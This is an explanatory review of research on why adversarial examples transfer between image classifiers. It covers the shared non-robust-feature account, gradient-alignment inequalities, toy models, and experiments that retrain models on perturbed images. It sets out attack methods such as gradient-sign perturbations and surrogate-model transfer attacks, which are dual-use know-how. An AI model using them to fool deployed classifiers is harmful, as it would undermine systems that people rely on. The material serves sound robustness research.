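# Do adversarial examples transfer between models because the models share non-robust features?

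## What transfers, and what the shared-feature explanation claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including some with a different design that were trained on different pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this happens because networks trained separately on the same task come to rely on the same patterns in the data. These patterns predict the right class well on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can make them indicate the wrong one.

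### Perturbations, budgets and adversarial training

The best-known adversarial example began with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reproduce the example in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

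They computed the pattern from the network itself. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss small, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, pixel by pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the loss larger. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. For the panda, ε was .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Such a small change works because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, and n is large for a photograph.

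The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm, used in the panda example, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Ilyas and colleagues mostly used an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels.

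Adversarial training is the usual defence. At each step the trainer looks for the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget, then updates the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinarily trained network got 95.25% of unperturbed test images right and none of those perturbed within the 0.5 budget. A network trained adversarially at that budget got 90.83% of the unperturbed images right and 70.90% of the perturbed ones.

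In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model (often called the "surrogate") and then tries it on a receiving model (often called the "target" or "victim"). Transfer is untargeted if the receiving model gives any wrong answer, and targeted if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose.

### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2 norm, that would make a network assign it a class they chose. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a prominent classifier of the time, classified every one as an ostrich. They wrote that one would naturally expect such finely tuned perturbations to be accidents of a single training run, in which case a second network should be unaffected.

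"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a test of transfer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 60,000 training images were split into two halves. Two networks of different sizes were trained on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, was trained on the other. Perturbations computed on the first network produced an error rate of 26.2% in the differently sized network and 5.9% in the network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size produced between 2.2% and 2.6%, hardly more than the errors on clean digits. Enlarging the perturbations from an average pixel change of about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction, raised the two error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the larger size still produced less than 3%.

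So the direction of the change causes the errors, and its effect partly carries over to a network trained on none of the same images. Sharing a training set helped transfer more than sharing layer sizes did, which is slightly hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies only on what the two halves of the data have in common.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer in other kinds of models as well as neural networks. They trained five kinds of models on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are linear, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Examples also transferred between different kinds of models. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified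 87.42%. The neural network was more resistant, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples computed on any one model. These results show that transfer is not limited to deep networks. However, the rates are weak evidence about photographs altered as faintly as the panda, because the perturbations were large, with pixel changes of 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the attacks on networks.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that also succeed on the receiving model, and it depends on what counts as success. One of the linear models that Szegedy and colleagues tested misclassified 21.1% of the digits perturbed on a neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed digits, so the perturbations did not raise its error rate. If such ordinary errors count as transfer, a weak receiving model looks easily fooled. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in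 *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, therefore counted only images that both models had classified correctly before perturbation and whose perturbed version fooled the source model.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be rare but scattered densely among ordinary inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why separate models fail on the same examples, or why they often choose the same wrong class. They proposed instead that networks behave almost linearly and that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues also hold that models learn alike, but they attribute this to predictive patterns in the data. They doubt that linearity is a sufficient explanation, because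 less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that takes an image x and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature could be how furry an animal looks, or some faint texture that no person would notice.

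A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the distribution from which the data come. In words, the feature tends to be positive for images of one class and negative for images of the other, and ρ measures how reliable the tendency is.

A useful feature is robust if the tendency survives an adversary:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than zero

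The minimum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget, so the adversary picks the worst one for each image separately. In the sense that matters for transfer, a non-robust feature is clearly useful on ordinary data but fails this condition even when γ is zero, which means the adversary can make it point to the wrong class on average while staying within the budget.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) includes the budget explicitly in its formula, and a simple linear case shows its effect. Suppose a feature measures how far an image lies along one direction, and the data have standard deviation σ along that direction. Scaling the feature to unit variance means dividing the distance by σ. An L2 perturbation of size ε can then shift the feature by at most ε/σ, so an attack lowers its average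 correlation with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the correlation under attack is 0.3 for a budget of 0.25 and −0.2 for a budget of 0.5. The same feature is robust at the smaller budget and non-robust at the larger one. An equally useful feature along a direction where the data vary ten times as much keeps a correlation of 0.7 at the larger budget. Linear features of this kind are non-robust when the data vary little along their direction.

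The same holds for whole models. The adversarially trained network got 70.90% of images right under the 0.5 budget and 82.48% under a budget of 0.25.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Ordinary training increases the weight of any feature that predicts the label, whether it is ears and tails or an imperceptible texture. Adversarial training favors robust features because non-robust ones increase the loss under attack.

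Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their definitions, which they credit Goh with identifying. A feature can count as useful and non-robust even though everything predictive in it is robust. This happens when the feature is the sum of a robust feature and a function that is uncorrelated with the label but that a small perturbation can change greatly. The formal definition does not exclude such features, but Ilyas and colleagues reply that these features could not have produced their experimental results, because a model trained on them would not have generalised.

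### From shared features to shared errors

The argument for transfer runs as follows.

1. Non-robust features belong to the data distribution. They are regularities in how images and labels go together, and they exist whether or not any particular network uses them.
2. Ordinary training takes up any feature that predicts the label. Two networks trained on independent samples from one distribution are therefore likely to learn similar non-robust features.
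3. An attacker with a small budget cannot do much to the robust features, and so fools the source model by reversing non-robust ones.
4. The perturbation alters the image itself. Any receiving model that uses the same features in a similar way also gets reversed values, and makes an error.

The explanation depends mostly on the claim that separate networks learn similar features. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. A dataset could contain more non-robust features than any one network needs, so two networks might classify equally well using different ones. Even networks that use the same features may weight them differently. If the receiving model relies more on robust features, reversing the non-robust ones may not change the sign of its total. The explanation therefore predicts partial transfer, at a rate that depends on the pair of models, as Szegedy and colleagues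 had found.

An attacker might also fool the source model without touching any useful feature, by exploiting a quirk that this one network acquired in training. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples of this kind, which he describes as aberrations of the classifier that are not intrinsic to the data distribution. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point, saying that their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability. They head their section on transfer "Transferability can arise from non-robust features", and their experiments aim to show that shared features are one source of transfer. Much of the later argument is about how large a source they are. As a general explanation, the shared-feature account is the stronger claim that perturbations transfer because separately trained models use the same non-robust features.

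### What the account predicts

If the shared-feature explanation is right, adversarial examples should transfer more often between models whose features overlap more. A test of this prediction needs a measure of overlap that does not depend on transfer, or it would be circular. Ilyas and colleagues used a source model to perturb training images towards another class, labelled the images with that class, and trained several architectures on them. They then checked whether the architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most easily fooled by the source model's perturbations.

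If the shared-feature explanation is right, the receiving model should also tend to make the same mistake as the source model, because a non-robust feature is evidence for a particular class. If a perturbation gives an image of a cat the faint evidence that normally accompanies dogs, a second network that uses the same evidence should answer "dog". A perturbation that merely disrupted the second network could push it towards any class. However, agreement on the wrong class is only limited support for the shared-feature explanation, because Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation also predicts it. Some classes are also easy to confuse under any disturbance, so the observed agreement has to be compared with how often two models would agree anyway.

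The shared-feature explanation also predicts that perturbations that fail to transfer exploit something specific to the source model. A new model trained on images with these perturbations, labeled with the attacker's chosen classes, should then learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images. If it did learn something useful, the perturbations would contain real features of the data that other models had not learned, and transfer would be less closely tied to shared features than the explanation implies.

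Finally, models that learn different features should resist each other's perturbations, even if each is easy to fool directly. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case two years before Ilyas and colleagues published. They added to images of the digits 3 and 7 a two-pixel signal that identified the digit perfectly but that a linear model could not use. A linear model and a quadratic model trained on these images were both accurate and both vulnerable to small perturbations, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the case was artificial and left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way.

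### Other explanations

Other researchers explain transfer differently, although not all of their explanations exclude shared features. Some emphasize the geometry of the loss and of the decision boundaries, where a model's answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of two models usually lie closer to each other than to the data, so a perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary also crosses the other. Others point to features that survive slight adversarial training, which is training against perturbations far smaller than the attacker's. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the small patterns behind non-robust features are typically entangled with larger, robust ones, and reports that perturbations made on robust classifiers transfer better than those made on standard ones. A third explanation is based on superposition, in which a network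 stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other and an attacker can exploit the interference. On this view, two networks would share weaknesses to the extent that they arrange their features in similar ways.

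## Mathematical models of when a perturbation transfers

One inequality predicts whether a perturbation computed on one model will fool another. Its main quantity is gradient alignment, which is how closely the two models' loss gradients point in the same direction. The inequality is compatible with both the geometric and the shared-feature explanations of transfer. Shared features are one possible reason for alignment.

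### The first-order condition

Take a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A model computes a score f(x) for the image x and predicts the sign of the score. Its margin, y · f(x), is positive when the prediction is right, so an attacker has to push the margin below zero. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use the negative of the margin as the loss. The attacker follows the gradient gₛ of the source model's loss for a distance ε, measured in L2 norm:

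δ = ε · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

If the receiving model's score is nearly linear over that distance, its margin shrinks by the inner product of δ and its own loss gradient gᵣ. This equals ε · ‖gᵣ‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so the perturbation fools the receiving model when

ε · ‖gᵣ‖ · cos θ > y · fᵣ(x)

The cosine, which is the gradient alignment, is 1 when the gradients point the same way, as in a direct attack on the receiving model, and 0 when they are perpendicular. A transferred perturbation therefore has to be 1/cos θ times as large as a direct one, or twice as large at a cosine of 0.5 and ten times as large at 0.1. With more than two classes, untargeted transfer only requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one, while targeted transfer requires the chosen class to score higher than all the others, so the models have to agree more closely.

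Demontis and colleagues attribute transfer to the size of the receiving model's gradient, to gradient alignment, and to how much the source model's loss varies from one training set to another. The variance does not appear in the inequality, which takes the source gradient as given, but it matters because an attacker who climbs an irregular loss surface may stop at a peak that exists only in that source model. Multiplying a model's score by ten also multiplies its gradient and margin by ten without changing its answers, so a large gradient is a sign of weakness only relative to the margin. Demontis and colleagues compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, because gradient size depends on a model's complexity, and each algorithm controls complexity through different settings.

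They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version, and trained the source and receiving models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Among the models that they could attack directly, the simpler version of each kind had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. The simpler versions were also better sources on average, even with a fifth of the training data. When two models' gradients were better aligned, the damage from a transferred attack came closer to that from a direct one, as the inequality implies.

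The random forests do not fit the inequality. A decision tree compares single pixels with thresholds, so its output is flat almost everywhere and it has no useful gradient, yet perturbations from most other models fooled the forests at small budgets. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such thresholds occur at pixels that are mostly black in one class and white in the other, which makes them predictive and very easy to reverse. The attack changed nearly every pixel slightly, so it would have crossed some thresholds whatever the source model relied on. Its success therefore does not show that the models shared a non-robust feature. When Demontis and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by changing only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

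The inequality also assumes that the receiving model is close to linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed near-linearity as the cause of adversarial examples, and *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves a version of this claim. Most two-layer networks with random weights are almost linear over large regions, so one gradient step is enough to fool them. Trained networks can behave differently. For example, adversarial training against one-step attacks produces networks that resist a single step but not several, and the gradient at the original image is then a poor predictor of which perturbations will fool them.

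Measurements on large image classifiers are harder to reconcile with the inequality. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared models trained on a dataset with 1,000 classes and found that the cosines between their gradients were all close to 0, although untargeted adversarial examples transferred between them. A cosine close to 0 can still be well above chance, because for images of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be almost 20 times that. At that cosine, a transferred perturbation would have to be 20 times as large as a direct one, which is possible if the direct one is tiny. The gradients at the original image also describe only the first step of an attack, and many attacks take several steps and recompute the gradient each time. Even so,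 the result suggests that alignment at the original image explains only part of the transfer between large networks.

Low gradient alignment should at least limit transfer wherever the linear approximation holds. *DRIFT* (2025) applies this idea in a defence that puts several filters in front of a classifier and trains them to have dissimilar gradients. It bounds the probability that a perturbation computed through one filter succeeds through another, and the bound is proportional to ε, the size of the gradients and their alignment. The proof uses the same first-order expansion, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the linear approximation does.

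### An illustration with 400 coordinates

An invented example shows how shared features lead to transfer. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the data have many independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0.1y and variance 1. One coordinate predicts the label only 54% of the time. A model that adds up 400 of them has an average margin of 40 with a standard deviation of 20, so it is right 97.7% of the time. Each coordinate is a useful feature, but it is non-robust under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, because a shift of that size can move its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y.

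The attacker shifts all 400 of the source model's coordinates by 0.2 against the label, which lowers that model's accuracy to 2.3%. The receiving model also sums 400 coordinates, and its margin shrinks by 0.2 for each one it shares with the source model.

| Coordinates in common | Cosine between gradients | Receiving model's average margin | Receiving model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 97.7% |
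| 100 | 0.25 | 20 | 84.1% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 300 | 0.75 | −20 | 15.9% |
| 400 | 1 | −40 | 2.3% |

These models are linear, so the first-order condition is exact. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 4, and the receiving model's gradient has an L2 norm of 20. When the models share half their coordinates, the perturbation reduces the margin by 4 × 20 × 0.5 = 40, which equals the average margin.

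In this setup, gradient alignment equals feature overlap, but the accuracy loss is not proportional to them. The receiving model loses about 14 percentage points of accuracy when it shares a quarter of its coordinates with the source model, and about 48 when it shares half. The loss also depends on the size of the shift. Doubling it to 0.4 would reduce accuracy to 50% for the model that shares a quarter. A transfer rate is therefore not a direct measure of feature overlap.

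Transfer can also be asymmetric. Suppose model A adds up 400 coordinates and model B adds up only 100 of them, which makes B right 84.1% of the time. A's perturbation shifts every coordinate that B uses, and B's accuracy falls to 15.9%. B's perturbation leaves 300 of A's coordinates unchanged, and A's accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 84.1%. The cosine is 0.5 in both directions, and each attack lowers the other model's margin by 20, but B's average margin is only 10 while A's is 40. So models may still share features when perturbations transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

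Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate subsets of the input features. A perturbation tailored to one model should not fool the other, but a perturbation computed on a model that uses all the features should fool both.

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Perturbations from the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did, but perturbations from the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise. The nested example would lead us to expect this asymmetry if the networks use the linear models' evidence and a good deal more. The result doesn't prove that they do, because the networks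 could instead be using the same pixels in a nonlinear way.

### How much of the adversarial region models share

A perturbation can increase a model's loss without following the gradient exactly. If its direction has a cosine of α with the gradient, it achieves a fraction α of the largest possible increase. Tramèr and colleagues proved that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve that fraction, provided the image has at least that many pixels. If a tenth of the largest increase is enough to cause an error, the attacker can choose from 100 perpendicular directions.

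They counted such directions for pairs of digit classifiers, with an L2 budget of 5. This allows large perturbations, equivalent to changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 0.18. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source model, and about 25 of these also fooled the receiving model. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source model 99% of the time and the receiving model 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which are more often used for images, about 15 directions fooled the source model, and only about 2 of these transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the receiving convolutional network 63% of the time.

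These results show that two models can fail together over a whole region of perturbed images, but they do not measure how many features the models share. A model with a single linear feature has only one gradient direction, yet an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can fool it along many mutually perpendicular directions.

The distances between decision boundaries also show the effect of a large budget. Along the source model's adversarial direction, the average distance from a digit to the source model's boundary was 1.64, and the average distance from that boundary to the boundary of a second, undefended network was only 0.32. A perturbation of size 5 goes well past both boundaries. When the receiving network was adversarially trained, the distance between the two boundaries grew to 0.63, still too small to stop most transfer at that budget.

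### Accurate models that resist each other's perturbations

Two models can be accurate, and easy to fool directly, without being vulnerable to the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues built an example from linear and quadratic models that tell 3s from 7s. Perturbations with an L2 budget of 4 normally transfer between these models more than 60% of the time. They then altered the images so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. Neither pixel predicts the digit alone, so a linear model can't use them, but a quadratic model can use their product, which predicts the digit perfectly. If the quadratic model relies on that product, its gradient lies in the two central pixels, where the linear model has almost no weight, so the cosine between the gradients is close to 0. Fooling both models at once required adding their separate perturbations together.

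Charles and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample, in which two linear classifiers separate the same data perfectly but perturbing an input along either one's gradient does not fool the other. For instance, suppose all images of one class lie near the point (1, 1) and those of the other near (−1, −1). One classifier can use only the horizontal coordinate and the other only the vertical. Moving a point near (1, 1) far enough to the left fools the first classifier but does not affect the second.

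They also prove that all linear classifiers that separate the data share an adversarial direction, that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points. This direction is a weighted sum of training points, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. Any classifier that gets all these points right has a positive inner product with that sum. In the example above, the shared direction is the diagonal, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each classifier. Another version of the theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples. If both are confidently right on most of their own data, then with high probability one direction works against both for most of the training points.

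The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. Charles and colleagues describe three points, two of one class at the top and one of the other class below and between them. A linear classifier separates them with a horizontal line, so its adversarial direction for the lower point is straight up. A small network can also classify all three points correctly, but assign the lower point's class to a region that extends upwards without limit between the other two, so moving the lower point up never changes its classification. However, the direction from an example of one class to an example of the other fools certain two-layer networks as well as the linear classifiers.

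None of these theorems requires the perturbation to be small, and Charles and colleagues leave limits on its size to future work. The size matters because changing an image of a 3 enough towards a 7 will fool almost any classifier, and a person as well. The theorems show that accurate models must share some weaknesses, but the shared-feature explanation needs the stronger result that they share weaknesses to small perturbations.

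An attacker can also avoid transfer deliberately. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) maximised the loss of one network while keeping the loss of another low. On CIFAR-10, ordinary perturbations computed on a ResNet50 network fooled it 99.61% of the time and a VGG16 network 74.78% of the time. The selective perturbations fooled ResNet50 99.55% of the time but VGG16 only 1.24% of the time. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the rate for VGG16 fell from 50.28% to 0.58%.

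The first-order condition shows that selective perturbations don't have to exploit features that one model has learned and the other has not, as Wang and colleagues suggest they do. Whenever the two models' gradients are not parallel, the attacker can remove the part of the perturbation that affects the receiving model and enlarge the rest to the full budget. At a cosine of 0.5, this preserves 87% of the effect on the source model. This is possible even if the models use identical features, as long as they weight them differently. The experiment does show that many perturbations can fool only one model even when ordinary attacks transfer at a high rate.

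### Why the gradients of separate models align

The first-order condition describes when a perturbation transfers, but not why two separately trained models would have aligned gradients. If the gradients align because both models use the same predictive patterns, the geometric and shared-feature explanations describe the same events at different levels. The explanations conflict only when the gradients align for another reason.

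The difference between class means is the clearest case of alignment that comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then moved each digit towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4 along the difference between the two averages. This perturbation, computed without using any model, reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

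Their theorem treats a classifier as a fixed transformation of the image followed by a linear model. The perturbation fools the classifier on some images if the linear part points sufficiently towards the difference between the transformed class means, and if the transformation mostly preserves the direction of the shift. Every model they tested met the first condition, and they found that any linear or quadratic model that failed this condition was inaccurate on this task. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, and it was also the hardest to fool. So on this task, simple models that are accurate must have partly aligned gradients, because they all have to use the same direction in the data. However, the altered digits sometimes show a faint trace of the other digit, so this direction is partly visible to people, unlike the imperceptible textures that Ilyas and colleagues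 had in mind.

A theoretical result about training suggests that less visible features could cause transfer in a similar way. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analyse data that contain both robust and non-robust features. They prove that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature and that adversarial perturbations then point against it. The theorem covers a single network, but if two networks trained separately on such data both learn the same non-robust feature, their perturbations should point the same way. The theorem does not establish how closely photographs resemble the data in the proof.

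Other theory concerns what the perturbations contain. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the finding that a network trained on adversarial images with seemingly wrong labels can still classify ordinary images. A linear model shows how this is possible. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on a balanced training set makes the weights proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, and so to the difference between the class means. A perturbation along these weights adds a faint copy of that difference to an image. Now give every image a random new label tᵢ, perturb it by ε towards that label, and take one gradient step on a second model. Its weights become proportional to

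Σ tᵢxᵢ + n · ε · w

where n is the number of images and w is the first model's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Because the labels are random, the terms of the sum largely cancel, and its size grows only with √n, while the second term grows with n. For images with an L2 norm of 30 and an ε of 0.5, the second term is larger once there are more than about 3,600 images. With many more images than that, the second model classifies ordinary images much as the first does, although half of its training labels looked wrong.

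In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal samples, meaning that the inner product of any two training images is zero. They show that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a network to generalise from them. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary samples except in specific regions. These results support the claim that perturbations carry real evidence about classes. They are less informative about transfer, because a network that can learn these features from perturbations may not use them when trained on ordinary images. The orthogonality assumption also does not fit real images, since those of the same class resemble each other.

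Alignment can have causes that involve no predictive feature. In a variation on the earlier illustration, two models share none of their 400 useful coordinates, but both also add up the same 400 noise coordinates, which have a mean of 0 in both classes. Each model is right 92.1% of the time. The attacker shifts all 800 of the source model's coordinates by 0.2 against the label. This leaves the receiving model's useful coordinates unchanged, but the shift in the noise coordinates lowers its average margin from 40 to −40 and its accuracy to 7.9%, so the attack transfers almost completely. A new model trained on perturbations of these noise coordinates would learn nothing about ordinary data, so retraining can in principle distinguish this cause from shared features.

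Models trained on the same images might give weight to the same noise, because they would pick up the same accidental correlations, but models trained on independent data are unlikely to. That would help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw more transfer between networks trained on the same half of the digits than between networks trained on different halves. Models that start from the same pretrained network could also inherit common quirks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer between detectors of faked media depends strongly on what the two detectors have in common. A shared backbone (the main network inside a detector) mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so the detectors may have inherited useful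 features, quirks or both.

The training method may be another cause. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero when at least one model was non-robust, but consistently positive between adversarially trained models, even those with different architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern, and a standard attack transferred between the robust models about as well as one designed for transfer. These results fit poorly with the shared-feature account, under which ordinarily trained models should have many non-robust features in common. Shared features may still explain the similarity between the robust models, since adversarial training leaves fewer predictive patterns for them to use, but these features would be mainly robust.

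## Training new models on another model's perturbations

Training a new model on perturbed images can help show whether the perturbations exploit predictive features or only useless quirks, because the model can't learn anything from useless quirks that would help it with ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues ran this test, then used it to compare architectures.

### How the relabelled dataset works

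Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to perturb the training images. For each image they chose a new class and took 100 gradient steps towards it, keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation at or below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs of animals in nine groups. They then labelled the perturbed image with the new class. The perturbation is barely visible, so a cat perturbed towards "deer" looks like a normal photograph of a cat with the wrong label.

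The dataset has two versions. In the random version, each new class was drawn at random. In the permuted version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

A two-class example shows why this difference matters. Suppose the original label y is +1 or −1, a robust feature averages 1.0y, and a non-robust feature averages 0.1y. The attacker can shift each feature by 0.2 towards the new label t. In the permuted version t is always −y, so the robust feature averages −1.0t before the attack and −0.8t after it, while the non-robust feature goes from −0.1t to +0.1t. On average, the non-robust feature now points towards the new label, but the robust feature still points strongly towards the original one.

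A model trained on these images can use both features, but it learns to treat the robust one as evidence for the opposite class. On ordinary test images, the robust feature therefore pushes its prediction toward the wrong class, while the non-robust feature pushes it toward the right one. If its test accuracy is above chance, the non-robust features must have outweighed the robust ones.

The random version is less clear-cut because a model could also learn something useful from the robust feature. Before the attack, neither feature is related to the new label on average. Afterwards, both average 0.2t.

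### What the new models learned

The new models did much better than chance on ordinary test images, even when they had trained on permuted labels:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Its nine groups combine 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs, so accuracy probably depends mostly on how well a model recognises dogs. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, the CIFAR-10 models scored 55% with random labels and 44% with permuted ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0%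 with random labels and 33.4% with permuted ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the model trained on permuted labels relied on robust features. They tested it on ordinary images but counted the next class in the list as correct, as the training labels had. It scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained model instead, the new model scored 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones. Perturbations this small seldom change a robust model's answer, so they carried little evidence for the new class, and the new model mostly learned to assign images to the next class, for example by labeling cats as deer. Small perturbations computed on a trained model therefore don't necessarily teach a new model to classify ordinary images correctly.

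Robust features did contribute to the random-label result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the true contribution could be larger because he used only linear features. He compares this with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With permuted labels, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features were misleading. The test of transfer between architectures used permuted labels, so this leakage is unlikely to explain its outcome.

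Eric Wallace also objected that the new model might just be copying the source model. Each relabelled image shows how the source model answers, and with enough answers a new model could learn to reproduce its behaviour, which is called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the new model can't be copying the source's weights, because the experiment also works when the two models have different architectures. It could be copying the source's features, but they say that this is their own hypothesis. If those features were useless on ordinary images, a model that copied them would be inaccurate on those images too.

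This reply is convincing about whether the features are useful, but it doesn't establish whether another architecture would learn the same features from ordinary images, where robust features agree with the label and may be easier to learn. The shared-feature account requires that it would, because adversarial examples transfer to models that were never trained on the source model's perturbations.

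### The test with five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues addressed this gap by comparing architectures. They trained a VGG-16, an Inception-v3, a ResNet-18, a DenseNet and a new ResNet-50 on the permuted dataset they had made with the original ResNet-50, then measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test images. This accuracy is a proxy for how much an architecture's non-robust features overlap with the original ResNet-50's. They also measured how often the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained models of the same five architectures.

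In the published graph, the five test accuracies lie between about 25% and 50%, and the transfer rates between about 60% and 100%. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often, as expected if adversarial examples transfer because models share non-robust features.

At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted transfer, counting an attack as successful only if the receiving model gave the class the attacker had chosen. The transfer rates were lower, on a scale from 0 to 80%, but the same relationship appeared. This makes it less likely that the relationship arises just because some architectures are fragile. Any disturbance might push a fragile model into errors, but it would not reliably push the model towards the attacker's class.

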